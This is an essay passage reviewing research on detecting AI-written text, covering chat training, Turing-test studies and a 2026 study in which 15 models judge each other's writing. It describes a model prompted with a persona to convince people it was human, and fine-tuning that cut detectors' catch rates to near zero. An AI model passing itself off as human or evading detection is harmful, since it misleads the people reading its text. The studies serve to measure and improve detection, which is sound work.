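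In the news paragraphs studied in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up about a third of the journalists' text in both 2023 and 2025. They made up a similar share of the older models' text (35% to 39%), but only 1% to 4% of the newer models'. Sentence length could therefore help a detector more with the newer models than with the older ones. Part of the change may come from the prompts, since the older models continued a text, while the newer ones were asked to write a paragraph.

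Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found a similar effect of chat training. They had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to social media posts, then trained classifiers to tell the replies from human ones. With a standard prompt, the classifiers were right at least 85% of the time. Models without chat training were the hardest to detect, and a model with 70 billion parameters was no more humanlike than much smaller ones. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) likewise reports that detectors tended to do better on a model's general text after chat training.

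Larger and newer models didn't always write more like people in other tests either. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), every model's text differed more from a human sample than a second human sample did, and fairly small Qwen models produced the most humanlike conversation, stories and news. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated particular reviewers, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro were among the four furthest from the human reviews. But *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research on Japanese text in which OpenAI's o1 was closer to human writing than the older GPT-4o.

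### What models can do when asked to sound human

A model's usual style may be a poor guide to how well it can imitate people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. That fell to 36% when the prompt still told it to convince people it was human but gave it no persona.

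The 73% is also evidence that GPT-4.5 did not write like the human participants. If the two had been indistinguishable, judges would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human about half the time. The judges noticed a difference but misread it, so reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of the games.

Further training can reduce detection much more than a prompt can. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three chatbots for excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of famous authors. Pangram caught 97% of the excerpts and GPTZero caught 91%. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. Pangram caught 3% of the new excerpts and GPTZero caught none.

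Readers with creative writing degrees strongly preferred excerpts by human writers to those that models produced from ordinary prompts. But they preferred excerpts from specially trained models to the human ones, strongly for faithfulness to the author's style and only slightly for writing quality. Training and running a model cost a median of $81 per author.

This is the strongest evidence for the pessimists, but it doesn't show that models become harder to detect as they become more capable. The researchers took an existing ChatGPT model and changed what it was trained to imitate. A student could in theory do the same with old essays, but most students have written far less than a published novelist, and the study didn't test collections that small.

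Geng and Poibeau expect human and machine writing to become more alike, though not identical, as people pick up habits from the models they use. If people do pick up those habits, detection could become harder even if models stopped improving.

### Fifteen models judge each other's writing

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether text from newer models is harder to detect. The researchers chose 15 models from three periods: two from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024–25, and eight from 2026. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, from prompts matched to 1,000 human texts. The researchers set temperature and top-p to 1 and asked for continuous prose without headings or lists, which removed some easy clues.

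Every model then judged the human texts and all 15,000 machine texts and explained each verdict, which produced 233,428 usable answers. The table shows the share of AI texts that the detectors missed, by the period of the model that wrote them.

| Detectors from | Missed, 2023–early 2024 text | Missed, 2024–25 text | Missed, 2026 text | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
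| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Text from newer models was harder to detect for all but the oldest detectors, which labeled nearly everything human. The 2026 detectors missed about twice as much text from 2026 models as from earlier ones. Among OpenAI's models, the 15 detectors averaged 79% accuracy when the machine texts came from GPT-3.5, 78% for GPT-4o and 75% for GPT-5.5, as calculated from the published results.

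The best detectors' accuracy hardly changed, however. GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed between 98.4% and 99.0%, whichever model had written the machine texts. Three weaker detectors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo V2.5 Pro and GLM-5.1, account for more than four fifths of the 2026 group's drop in accuracy from 2024–25 text to 2026 text.

These results also give a minimum for TV, because the gap between any detector's true and false positive rates can't be larger than TV. When half the texts are human, that gap is twice the accuracy, minus 1. GPT-5.5 was right 98.8% of the time when Claude Opus 4.7 had written the machine texts, so the TV between those texts and the human ones must be about 0.98 or more, which is high enough that the theorem hardly limits detection.

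That figure applies only to this collection. The human texts came from an existing public dataset, and any quirk in how its makers gathered or formatted them would add to the distance. The AI texts were responses to ordinary requests, and nobody tried to disguise them. Pangram caught 3% of ChatGPT's imitations of single authors, which implies a minimum TV of only 0.03 for those texts. The true distance could be much larger, since a detector trained on such imitations might do far better.

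### A harder target or a better detector?

Results from different years usually change both the text and the detector. Yuan, Guo and colleagues' design makes it possible to separate the two. Detectors from 2024–25 were right 61.9% of the time with AI text from their own period, and 2026 detectors 91.5% of the time with text from theirs. That is a rise of 29.6 percentage points, made up of two opposite changes:

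| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer detectors, same 2024–25 text | 61.9% | 95.1% | +33.2 |
| Newer text, same 2026 detectors | 95.1% | 91.5% | −3.6 |

The text became harder to detect, but general-purpose models improved as detectors by about nine times as much. These are averages over different numbers of models, chosen partly by which were still available, so the exact ratio means little.

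Specialized detectors can also improve while the text stays the same. On a collection of texts that models had rewritten, polished or expanded, Hao and colleagues' detector scored about 20 percentage points higher than the best of six older methods. The comparison favors the new detector because it had trained on part of that collection, while some of its rivals, such as Binoculars, had not. But the result shows that the revised texts still contained evidence the older methods had not used.

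A detector may lose accuracy on newer text simply because it hasn't learned the new model's habits, as happened to the expert reader who missed most of o1-pro's articles. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the text is more human. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a new detector for each generation of models, using the same method and amount of text, and test it on new text from that generation. If newer models do write more like people, accuracy should still fall from one generation to the next.
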